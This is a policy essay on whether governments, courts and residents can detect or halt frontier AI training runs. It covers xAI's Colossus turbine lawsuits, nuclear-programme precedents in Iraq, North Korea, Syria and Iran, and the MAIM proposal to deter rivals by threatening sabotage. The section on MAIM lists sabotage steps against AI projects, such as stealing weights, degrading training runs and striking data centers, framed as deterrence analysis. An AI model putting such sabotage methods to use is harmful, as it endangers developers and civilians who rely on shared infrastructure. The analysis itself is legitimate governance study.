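America's partners have more leverage than its rivals. Nvidia's chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's lithography machines from the Netherlands. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips use. All three governments can require export licenses.

Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to add computing capacity equal to about 710,000 H100s by February 2027, or nearly 300,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A Taiwanese or South Korean embargo could prevent much of that expansion, unless SpaceX already had the chips. A Dutch ban on new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep using the ones it owns. Like American controls on DeepSeek, an embargo would limit later training runs but wouldn't stop the current one.

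These governments do use such powers, but not against the United States. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, at American urging. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which was pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days.

American allies would lose a great deal by using the same powers against Washington. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. ASML depends on an American subsidiary for the light sources in its best machines, so Washington could retaliate against the Dutch directly. Orders for AI chips also bring TSMC and SK Hynix a large share of their revenue. An ally would probably accept these losses only if it feared the training run more than losing American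 protection, and no allied government has suggested that it does. Taiwan's leverage may also decline, because TSMC has begun making Blackwell chips in Arizona.

### The turbines at Colossus 1

Unlike foreign governments, residents near the sites can take xAI to an American court. Their dispute with the company is about air pollution. The grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus 1 at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

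At the end of March 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, had the site photographed from an airplane. The pictures showed 35 turbines, more than double the number previously disclosed. SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* recounts that Memphis mayor Paul Young then said only 15 were running. SELC sent up another flight with a thermal camera. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization that SELC represents, the new images showed nearly all the turbines giving off significant heat.

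The evidence from Memphis was unusually good because an official's statement could be checked from a low-flying airplane within two weeks. At Horinger, analysts had only indirect signs of activity. A foreign state could not legally send such an airplane over Memphis, but it could have counted the turbines from a satellite.

The turbines' legal status was harder to establish. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and it calls the other 20 a clear violation. The NAACP says the company installed its turbines without any permits. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reports that more than 30 temporary turbines had operated under a 364-day rule, which suggests that the county considered them exempt because they would stay for less than a year. If so, the images revealed a large source of pollution but not necessarily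 a violation of any rule the county was willing to enforce.

The Shelby County Health Department did not order the turbines to stop. An SELC attorney says in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that his organization had hoped the department would step in after seeing the thermal images, but it never did. In July 2025 the department instead approved a permit for 15 permanent turbines. xAI welcomed the decision and said in a statement carried by the television station WREG that its emissions controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one that December, after a seven-hour hearing attended by hundreds of people.

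By October 2025 a satellite image showed only 12 turbines at Colossus 1, fewer than the permit allowed. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that xAI had responded to complaints, and cites the episode as a case where overhead images helped hold a company to its obligations. In *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, the Greater Memphis Chamber instead attributes the removal to a new substation, which had begun supplying 150 megawatts from the grid, and says the company needed about half of the operating turbines only until a second substation opened. Public pressure may have sped up the removal, but xAI appears to have given up turbines that it was about to replace anyway.

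Epoch AI's estimates include one drop in capacity, at Colossus 1, which went from 276,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 to 209,000 in September and had recovered by November. Workers were replacing chillers with cooling towers at the time, so the renovation probably caused the drop. Epoch AI does not connect it with the turbine dispute.

### A power plant across the state line

Colossus 2 is just north of the Mississippi border, and xAI put the turbines for it on the other side, in Southaven. Epoch AI suggests the company may have done this to get faster approval. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months.

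Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) relays a local news report that the plant had 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that also represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that 27 of the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The nearest homes are half a mile away.

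In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that large gas turbines need permits, and the NAACP's lawyers immediately asked the Memphis authorities to follow that position. In Mississippi, the ruling seems to have made little difference at first. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that a thermal drone filmed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the ruling. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse argued that the EPA had a legal duty to act if Mississippi did not. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says the agency had not acted by the time he raised the issue that spring.

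Mississippi eventually issued a permit allowing xAI's affiliate MZX Tech to operate 41 turbines. The NAACP and two other groups challenged the permit on April 9, arguing that it violated the law and endangered people's health (NAACP, 2026).

### The case in federal court

The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue polluters. According to the Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), the NAACP sent the required notice of its claims on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14. On May 6 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued. By June 15, when the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and end it, Colossus 2 had four times its January capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate.

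The Justice Department wrote that the NAACP was threatening national security by seeking to cut off power for AI that supports military operations (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that a Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok model, connected to the Maven targeting system, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. It also reports a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state. According to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*, Mississippi also argued that the lawsuit threatened its ability to regulate its own environment.

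Using Grok to help choose targets is inference, which needs far less capacity than Colossus 2 has. The government's argument doesn't depend on xAI training its next model there. But the same turbines power both inference and training, so protecting the electricity for military use also protects any training on the site. Other developers could benefit in the same way if armed forces come to rely on their models.

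Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the case. She ruled on October 19 that the EPA's administrator could join the lawsuit but could not dismiss it over the NAACP's objection, and the appeals court declined to pause the proceedings. Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the government did have the power to dismiss the suit. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) explains the government's constitutional theory that enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so a private lawsuit cannot continue against its wishes.

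On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the company said it had relied on the state regulator's advice. Brown accepted that the regulator had given that advice, but held that it did not bind the court and that the plant was not exempt as a "mobile source". The ruling seriously weakened xAI's main defense, but Brown had still not decided whether the company was liable, and by the end of October she had not ordered any turbine to stop.

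The NAACP is asking for pollution controls and for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum for 27 turbines would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. That is about 3% of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 has cost, so a company racing to build the best model might simply pay it.

An order to switch off the turbines would be much more effective. The 27 turbines in the original complaint can generate at least 495 megawatts, about half of Colossus 2's present IT power, and the plant has since added more turbines. But there are no reports that the county, the EPA or a court has interrupted computing at either site.

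### Why the computers kept running

The plaintiffs needed to show only that the turbines were operating without the required permits, not that a training run was under way, and a thermal camera was enough to show that the turbines were operating. This made their case much easier to prove than a foreign government's would be, but it also limits what they can win. xAI can train whatever it likes if it installs the right filters and gets valid permits, or if it connects the site to the grid, as it did at Colossus 1.

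The court has been slow compared with AI development. Brown ruled on October 30, 259 days after the NAACP's notice in February, which is almost enough time for three consecutive 90-day runs. An injunction could still interrupt a future run, but xAI would have months of warning to find other power or move its most important work.

Above all, the plaintiffs lacked a government willing to act. The county approved turbines at Colossus 1, and Mississippi exempted those in Southaven and later permitted many of them. The EPA confirmed that the law required permits but did not enforce it, even though the Clean Air Act lets the agency order an immediate stop when pollution poses an imminent and substantial danger to public health. Officials had reasons to support the site, including investment and, in the federal government's case, a war. They also had the photographs, which might have led to a shutdown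 within weeks if they had wanted one.

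## Nuclear programmes that were seen from outside: Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

No country is publicly known to have stopped another's frontier training run, so people who write about controlling AI often look to the history of nuclear weapons, which includes several projects that foreigners discovered early and tried to stop. A state that wants a bomb has to spend years building large, specialized plants, usually with some foreign equipment. Supporters of an AI treaty tend to cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Supporters of sabotage cite Israeli and American attacks on plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

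The hardest part of making a bomb is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its core. A state makes plutonium by running a reactor and then separating the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. It enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which raise the share of the isotope U-235 from its natural 0.7% to about 90%. Outsiders can often find the reactors and centrifuge plants, but both also have civil uses, so the state can usually offer an innocent explanation.

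### Iraq's reactor at Osirak

Other countries knew about Iraq's Osirak research reactor from the start. Iraq bought it from France in 1976 and built it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, under IAEA safeguards. Iraq said the reactor was for science, while Israel was convinced that it supported a secret weapons programme. Israeli F-16s destroyed it on June 7, 1981. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because a later attack could cause a meltdown.

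France also had some control over the reactor. It had pledged to shut Osirak down if it detected work on weapons, according to an article on the raid from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. France also supplied the fuel and could withhold it, much as a chip exporter can withhold chips before delivery. Israel did not trust this arrangement, and its raid destroyed the reactor.

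Opinion of Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor has changed more than once. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, governments condemned it almost universally at first, but later came to see it as proof that force could halt a weapons programme with little harm to the attacker. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor and a thank-you note.

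Using several new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. According to USC Dornsife, her article drew on interviews with several of Iraq's nuclear scientists and called the country's pursuit of a bomb before the raid "directionless and disorganized". The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route, but ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, the country was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

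Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that an intact reactor might have brought it closer to one. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, partly answers them by arguing that Iraq wanted Osirak for learning skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not monitor, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons there. The raid may therefore have removed a long-term option while giving Saddam Hussein a reason to pursue a bomb at once. Her evidence is strong on what Iraq did after 1981, but nobody can know what it would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone.

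American officials expected this mixed result. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon. The article also says that the raid and the Iran-Iraq War ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear companies and drove the programme into secrecy.

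Outsiders then lost track of Iraq's programme. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha through the 1980s while Iraqi scientists did secret work in other buildings on the same site. When the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty. Iraq had accepted much broader inspection powers as a condition of the ceasefire, and the inspectors used them to dismantle most of what the bombers had missed. Even so, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it wrongly believed that the programme had restarted.

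### North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon

In the early 1980s, American satellites photographed a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. It started up in 1986. A much larger building that appeared nearby turned out to be a reprocessing plant. North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it first admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992.

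North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis of samples from the plant soon indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, which satellites could not have shown. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had his staff plan an air strike, and they were confident that it would destroy the plants. But Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected hundreds of thousands of casualties in a war. The United States knew what the site was for, could destroy it and still had time to act,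 but it was reluctant to risk such a war.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, before President Clinton had to decide, and his talks led to the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In exchange, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons.

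The freeze lasted eight years. The larger reactors, which together could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never operated. Braut-Hegghammer's brief cites the agreement as evidence that engagement works better than isolation for containing a state that is developing a bomb.

But the inspectors could only monitor what the agreement covered. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and soon stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and reprocessed the 8,000 rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006.

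Critics of the Agreed Framework argue that North Korea used it as cover for cheating. Its defenders reply that the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium production because of an enrichment effort that was years from producing anything. Both arguments have some force, but North Korea built its first bombs from plutonium, the material it had stopped producing under the agreement.

In November 2010 North Korean officials surprised the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker by showing him a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had kept photographing the site, but the North Koreans had installed the machines inside an existing building after the last foreign inspectors left in 2009. North Korea had already tested two bombs, and the discovery gave outsiders no new way to stop its programme.

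### The reactor in Syria

Syria hid its reactor much better than Iraq or North Korea had. The reactor stood at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert. False walls and a roof disguised its shape, and buried pipes would have carried cooling water from the river, so there was no cooling tower to photograph. From above it looked like a plain square building. Israel recognized it only after obtaining, in early 2007, photographs taken inside. They showed a reactor very similar to the one at Yongbyon, and American officials concluded that North Korea had helped Syria build it.

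Israel asked the United States to bomb the Syrian site. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no reprocessing plant. President George W. Bush declined because of that low confidence. Israel's leaders considered the evidence sufficient, and Israel destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, shortly before the reactor could have started.

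Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. Its silence allowed Syria to claim that nothing important had happened, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins and put another building on top of them. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

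Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so this is the clearest case of force ending a project. The country had depended on North Korea for a reactor it could not easily have built itself, and it could no longer rely on secrecy. Rebuilding became even less likely after civil war broke out in 2011 and the Islamic State group controlled the area for several years. A richer and more stable country might have tried again.

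### Iran: sabotage, then an agreement

Iran's programme has lasted longer than the others and has faced almost every kind of outside pressure. An exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb.

Around the same time, the Stuxnet computer worm, which analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The sabotage did not kill anyone or start a war, and Iran took some time to understand it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. But it went on accumulating enriched uranium, and by 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges.

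The agreement of July 2015 slowed the programme much more. International sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports by then, and Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. It cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 and used only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It also stopped enrichment at Fordow, capped its enriched stockpile at about 200 kilograms of uranium and sent about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia.

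Iran was allowed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for a power station. This limit was important because enrichment takes less work as the percentage rises. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of U-235 in every 1,000, and nearly all the rest are U-238. To reach 3.67% without losing any U-235, centrifuges have to remove about 800 of the U-238 atoms. At 60%, fewer than five U-238 atoms are left, and removing four more gives about 90%. A country with enough 60% uranium has already done almost all the work of making material for a bomb.

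Inspectors could check these limits far more thoroughly than any satellite could. They had daily access to the enrichment plants and used cameras and electronic seals. They also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant. Iran could delay their visits to undeclared sites, but the agreement set a 24-day limit for resolving any dispute over access.

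US officials expressed the effect as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

| Date | State of the programme | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About 19,000 centrifuges and a large stockpile | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2016 | Limits and inspections in force | About 12 months |
| February 2023 | Enrichment up to 60%, much less monitoring | About 12 days |
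| November 2026 | Main plants wrecked, stockpile unaccounted for | Unknown |

A year would have given other governments time to detect a violation, negotiate and, if that failed, attack. Opponents objected that the agreement was temporary. The cap on centrifuges would have loosened after ten years and the limits on enrichment and the stockpile after fifteen, in early 2031.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran continued to observe them for about a year, then began to exceed them one by one.

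Further attacks made the programme harder to monitor. In November 2020 a leading Iranian nuclear scientist was assassinated. Iran blamed Israel, and the Iranian parliament then passed a law to restrict inspections. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors access to more sites. That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel again, and within days it began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time.

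In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and would never be able to reconstruct the record. The removal came three years before the first large air strikes, and from then on outsiders could not rule out a hidden store of centrifuges.

### The June 2025 strikes

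On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13 but never went, because Israel began bombing Iran that day.

The campaign lasted 12 days, and the United States joined it on June 22 with attacks on three nuclear facilities. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. The Pentagon estimated in July that it had set the programme back by one to two years. Iran's air defenses could not stop the attackers, and its retaliation against Israel and an American base in Qatar did not prevent further strikes. Iran was a much weaker opponent than North Korea had been in 1994, when American officials feared retaliation against Seoul.

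The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's enriched uranium stockpile on June 13, 2025, at 9,874.9 kilograms, almost fifty times the limit in the 2015 agreement. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. In late 2025 Iran had still given the agency no information about the stockpile and no access to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But in March 2026 the IAEA believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

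Air strikes could wreck Iran's centrifuges, but they came after the centrifuges had done most of the work needed to bring this uranium to weapons grade. To finish enriching it, Iran would need far fewer centrifuges than it had used at Natanz, and nobody outside the country knows how many it still has.

### What inspectors can see now

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In Cairo that September, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on how inspections would resume. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). On November 20 the board passed a resolution asking him to report on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

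On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all verification work in Iran. The new war damaged fewer nuclear sites than the earlier attacks. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in March, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the reactor at the Bushehr power station. Iran has since allowed inspectors into Bushehr, where they began work on June 1. Iran has declared 22 facilities, and inspectors have visited only those at Bushehr since the war began.

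For the rest, the agency has to rely on commercial satellite images, as do the analysts who study Horinger. In early February its staff noticed vehicles regularly using the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving the uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked, and did not let anyone in.

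The agency knows even less about the new enrichment plant. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the same tunnels, but the agency said in a confidential November report, quoted by Reuters, that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also cannot say how large Iran's uranium stockpile is or whether enrichment has stopped. The IAEA (2026) warned in February that the longer it goes without verifying the material, the greater the risk that the agency will be unable to give any assurance about it.

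In a statement to IAEA member states in November, Iran justified keeping the inspectors out by arguing that there was no guarantee the United States would not use information from inspections to plan further attacks. It also mentioned a current American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

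Iran has reasons to exaggerate this risk, and it was restricting inspections years before the bombing. The fear is still plausible for any state in its position. Inspectors who measure a stockpile learn where it is, and a state at war may not want its enemies to find out. A government would face much the same problem if it let inspectors into a data center that a rival was threatening to destroy.

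Iran can now also bargain over inspectors' access. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war and began 60 days of talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions relief. After the first round, Iran said inspectors could not visit the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi indicated the next day that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran insisted that this would happen only after a final deal.

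There has been no final deal. Fighting resumed in July, and talks were deadlocked in November. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 Iran sent nearly all of its enriched uranium to Russia.

### When watching a programme gave control

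Inspectors had the most influence while the state they were watching had something to gain from their presence. North Korea received fuel oil, and Iran got sanctions relief. In both countries, control weakened soon after the United States stopped providing the benefit, though it had better grounds for stopping with North Korea. The inspectors could not enforce the limits themselves. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two months later, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites.

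Attacks delayed nuclear programmes, but the length of the delay depended on the target. In her 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that a state with very little nuclear infrastructure might give up after an attack, because rebuilding would cost too much and foreign suppliers would be hard to find. A state close to making its own fissile material might become more determined, though cost and the fear of another attack could also discourage it. A state that had already mastered the whole process, and here her example was Iran, might move faster toward a bomb.

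Syria fits this hypothesis well. Iraq fits less well, because it also depended on foreign suppliers in 1981 but responded to that year's strike by starting a large weapons programme. Iraq had more money and more trained scientists than Syria, and did not fall into civil war. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since June 2025. This may mean that the strikes worked, that Iran's leaders have chosen to wait, or that outsiders cannot see what is happening.

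Attacking a nuclear programme can leave a government with less information about it, and the government may not notice this at first. Braut-Hegghammer warned that strikes can push a programme underground and give the outside world a false sense of security. This is close to what happened in Iraq in the 1980s. In Iran, outsiders know that they have lost sight of the uranium, so they are less likely to feel secure. But they would have to plan any new attack on the stockpile with less information than they had for the first one.

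The nuclear evidence is mixed on whether fear of retaliation would prevent attacks on data centers, as some AI writers assume. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. States were more likely to strike if they thought the other side might use a nuclear weapon or behave aggressively in other ways. But the risk of retaliation can still weigh heavily in a particular decision, as the danger to Seoul did in 1994.

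There are too few cases to settle the question. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and describes such attacks as relatively rare. Braut-Hegghammer's brief, which leaves out bombing during wider conflicts such as the Iran-Iraq War, lists only three up to 2011: Osirak, al-Kibar and the sabotage of a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943.

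### Where the comparison fails

Enriched uranium is scarce, and a bomb consumes it. Iran's 440.9 kilograms took years to produce and would make about ten bombs, so removing half of it would halve that number. But a developer can easily copy a trained model, and would still have the same model if someone found and deleted nine out of ten copies. Inspectors have lost track of several hundred kilograms of uranium that they had once verified, which suggests that copied files would also be hard to track.

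In one respect, though, delaying a rival may be more useful in AI. Uranium enriched in 2021 will still be usable in a bomb decades from now, while AI developers replace their best models within months. A government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival could therefore benefit from a delay that would be nearly useless against a nuclear programme.

Nuclear inspectors can also judge purpose more easily. Power stations generally use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and some research reactors, including one in Tehran, use 20%. Very few civil activities need more. The EU told the IAEA board that there was "no credible civilian justification" for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The enrichment level is therefore strong evidence of intent, and negotiators could write a limit such as 3.67% into an agreement with little harm to Iran's civil economy.

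Computing power has no equivalent threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a coding assistant, a model for weapons research, or a single model that does both. Banks and hospitals may use the same chips the following month. Destroying or closing a large data center would therefore harm many people who have nothing to do with the training run, just as the damage to Amazon's sites in the Gulf harmed its customers. A government would also find it much harder to give up large data centers than Iran did to give up most of its centrifuges.

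The most serious difference between these programmes and large AI projects is who is building them. None of the four states had nuclear weapons when other states attacked or considered attacking its plants, and three of them had no powerful ally willing to fight for them. The United States and China, home to the largest AI developers, can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. The record of Iraq, Syria and Iran might help predict what could happen to a national AI project in a weak or isolated state, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could do about Horinger or Colossus 2.

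A closer precedent may be China's own nuclear programme. The United States photographed it from spy planes and satellites in the early 1960s, and American officials seriously discussed attacking it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. On September 29 Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test a nuclear bomb, and China tested one 17 days later.

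## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They cite the American debate about attacking China's nuclear programme to show what governments will consider when they fear a rival's sudden rise, and they expect AI to create the same fear.

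The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project before it was finished, without waiting for an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear programme.

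### Why a rival would act

The paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could invent weapons faster than anyone else, and might also find a way to locate nuclear submarines or build a missile defense that could stop a retaliatory strike. If the rival lost control, the AI could endanger every country.

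They expect the danger to come mainly from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the developer would do a decade's work in a year. A rival that started six months behind and kept to the ordinary pace would end that year nine and a half years behind, so they don't think a lead is safe just because it is small today.

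The paper sets out an escalation ladder of what a threatened state might do:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
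| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. They argue that no data center above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or Slack. Training runs also go wrong on their own, so a developer might not notice sabotage. A government racing for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

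The claim that data centers are vulnerable is well supported, and Iran's attacks on Amazon have since strengthened it. There is much less evidence that governments already deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody observes threats or sabotage against AI progress today, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might stay secret, but a threat has to reach the other government to deter it. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seems to think in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and see no moment of defeat approaching.

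### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They say each government should make clear which projects it would find intolerable and how it would escalate, so that its rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to prepare better cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles. Governments would build large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos, and agree not to fortify the data centers. The model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

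Transparency would help governments distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. The paper suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could examine a developer's code and report only whether it was following the rules. Rivals might eventually share off-switches. The paper describes the standoff as a way to gain time rather than an arrangement likely to last for decades.

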